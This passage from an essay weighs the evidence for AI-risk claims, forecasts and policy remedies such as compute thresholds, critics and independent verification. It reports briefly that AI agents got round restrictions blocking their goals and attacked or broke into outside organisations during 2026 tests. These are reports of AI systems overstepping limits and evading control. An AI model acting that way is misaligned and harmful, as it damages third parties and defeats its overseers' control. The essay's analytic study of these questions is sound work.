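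| Separate lines of evidence | Several, all indirect | Several, but most extrapolate the same trends | Few, and none that compares them with alternatives |
| Predictions that could have failed | Some successes on a small scale | Good on computing and spending, poor on algorithms | Mixed |
| Critics who study it | Some came round, but the tournament's sceptics barely moved | Outsiders' dates moved 19 years earlier in eight years | Hardly tested |
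| Verdict | Mostly earned, except for high probabilities | Earned as a real possibility, unsettled as "likely" | Not shown to be earned |

MIRI's staff were worried about catastrophe by 2005, when the worry attracted very little money, and Karnofsky rejected MIRI's case before he funded work on it. People worried about the danger also predicted that AI agents would get round restrictions that blocked their goals. Agents did this in the summer of 2026, when they broke into real organisations during tests. That supports the claim that people can lose control of an AI system, but it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. The claim that such failures could lead to catastrophe still depends mostly on argument, which is probably why estimates of the risk vary so much.

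A civil servant can therefore treat "this could be catastrophic" as a conclusion many people have reached without being paid to. She shouldn't put the same trust in a colleague's probability estimate of 30% or 80%, because even two outside groups, the superforecasters at 0.4% and the machine-learning authors at 10%, differ by a factor of about 25.

The second claim is mainly a problem of social calibration. The machine-learning researchers think it more likely than not that machines will do every task better and more cheaply by 2046, two decades from now, but much less likely than not that machines will be able to take over every occupation by then. The institute's panel puts the probability of meeting its own demanding standard at under 40%. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so it might arrive before any of these standards is met. People with different employers widely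 agree that it could easily happen by 2046, but whether they consider it likely depends on the definition.

Outsiders' forecasts have moved towards the strategists' dates over the past decade, which counts in the strategists' favour, but both groups were responding to the same progress. If that progress is a misleading guide to what comes next, most of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

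Evidence for the third claim is much thinner. The MIT study's experts gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks, which supports regulation in general but isn't evidence for or against thresholds or tests. The Trump administration's decision to keep a testing body is better evidence, and so are the chip export restrictions that governments imposed for their own security reasons. But a government can adopt a policy without ranking it above the alternatives, and the people who developed if-then policies had often worked together.

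The results so far are also mixed. Tests succeeded in revealing that some models would attack outside systems, but the attacks happened during the tests. Anthropic loosened its if-then policy under competitive pressure. Rules based on computing power have a more predictable weakness. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch's measurements suggest, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train this year could be matched with about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, well below California's threshold. Defenders can reply that the threshold is meant to catch the largest models of the day, which also keep growing. That is reasonable, but it makes the rule a way of choosing which companies to watch, and the field has yet to show that watching them is the best use of political effort.

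### What might make agreement worth more

The easiest remedy is for people to report their independent impressions alongside their final views, but readers may then quote the first number, which is often less accurate. Some evidence supports collecting opinions before people discuss them. Miller notes in his review that Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon cite studies in which discussion made groups more extreme, while Jürgen Habermas cites others in which it brought people closer to the truth. Recording opinions both before and after discussion would satisfy both sides. The MIT study already worked in rounds. Experts rated each risk anonymously, saw how others had reasoned and then revised their ratings. Publishing the first and last ratings side by side would show how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

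Naming the sources of one's opinion also takes only a sentence, and Clarke's survey showed that people can do it. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers then discount the opinion correctly. A famous name might instead make them trust it more.

Paying critics costs more and has a mixed record. Open Philanthropy's essay prizes drew good objections but had no visible effect on its grants. The adversarial collaboration took eight weeks of 22 people's time and did not bring their views together, but it located the disagreement more precisely than years of public argument had. A critic also needs protection from the people who hire her. It would help if her contract paid the same whatever she concluded and let her publish without permission, though she may still want to be hired again.

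Separate funders do more, because they affect which work exists at all. If a sound but unconventional project has a 20% chance of appealing to any one funder, the chance that at least one of ten independent funders will support it is 89%. But if each funder also has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of the ten will fund it is 65%. More funders also need more grantmakers, who are scarce. The best evidence for accepting these drawbacks is a single case, reported by Open Philanthropy itself, in which the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supported technical research whose value Open Philanthropy was slow to see.

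Explicit research norms would affect the evidence directly. Navaie proposes eight principles for safety research and a scale for scoring how well a paper follows them. The proposal also sets graded levels of disclosure for results that are dangerous or commercially secret. When he applied the scale to eight published papers, the scores were consistent (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). So people can use the scale, but nobody has yet shown that papers with high scores are more often right.

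Independent verification is the most useful of these norms and the most expensive, because it means paying a second team to repeat or attack the first team's work. It also takes time, and a few months can make a result in this field obsolete. A laboratory that adopted the rule alone would publish later than its rivals, and Navaie accepts that this discourages anyone from going first. A large funder could remove much of the disadvantage by requiring verification of every major grantee's work and paying for it. Coefficient Giving is the only philanthropic funder big enough to do that for most of the field, so it would be wise to let someone else choose the verifiers.
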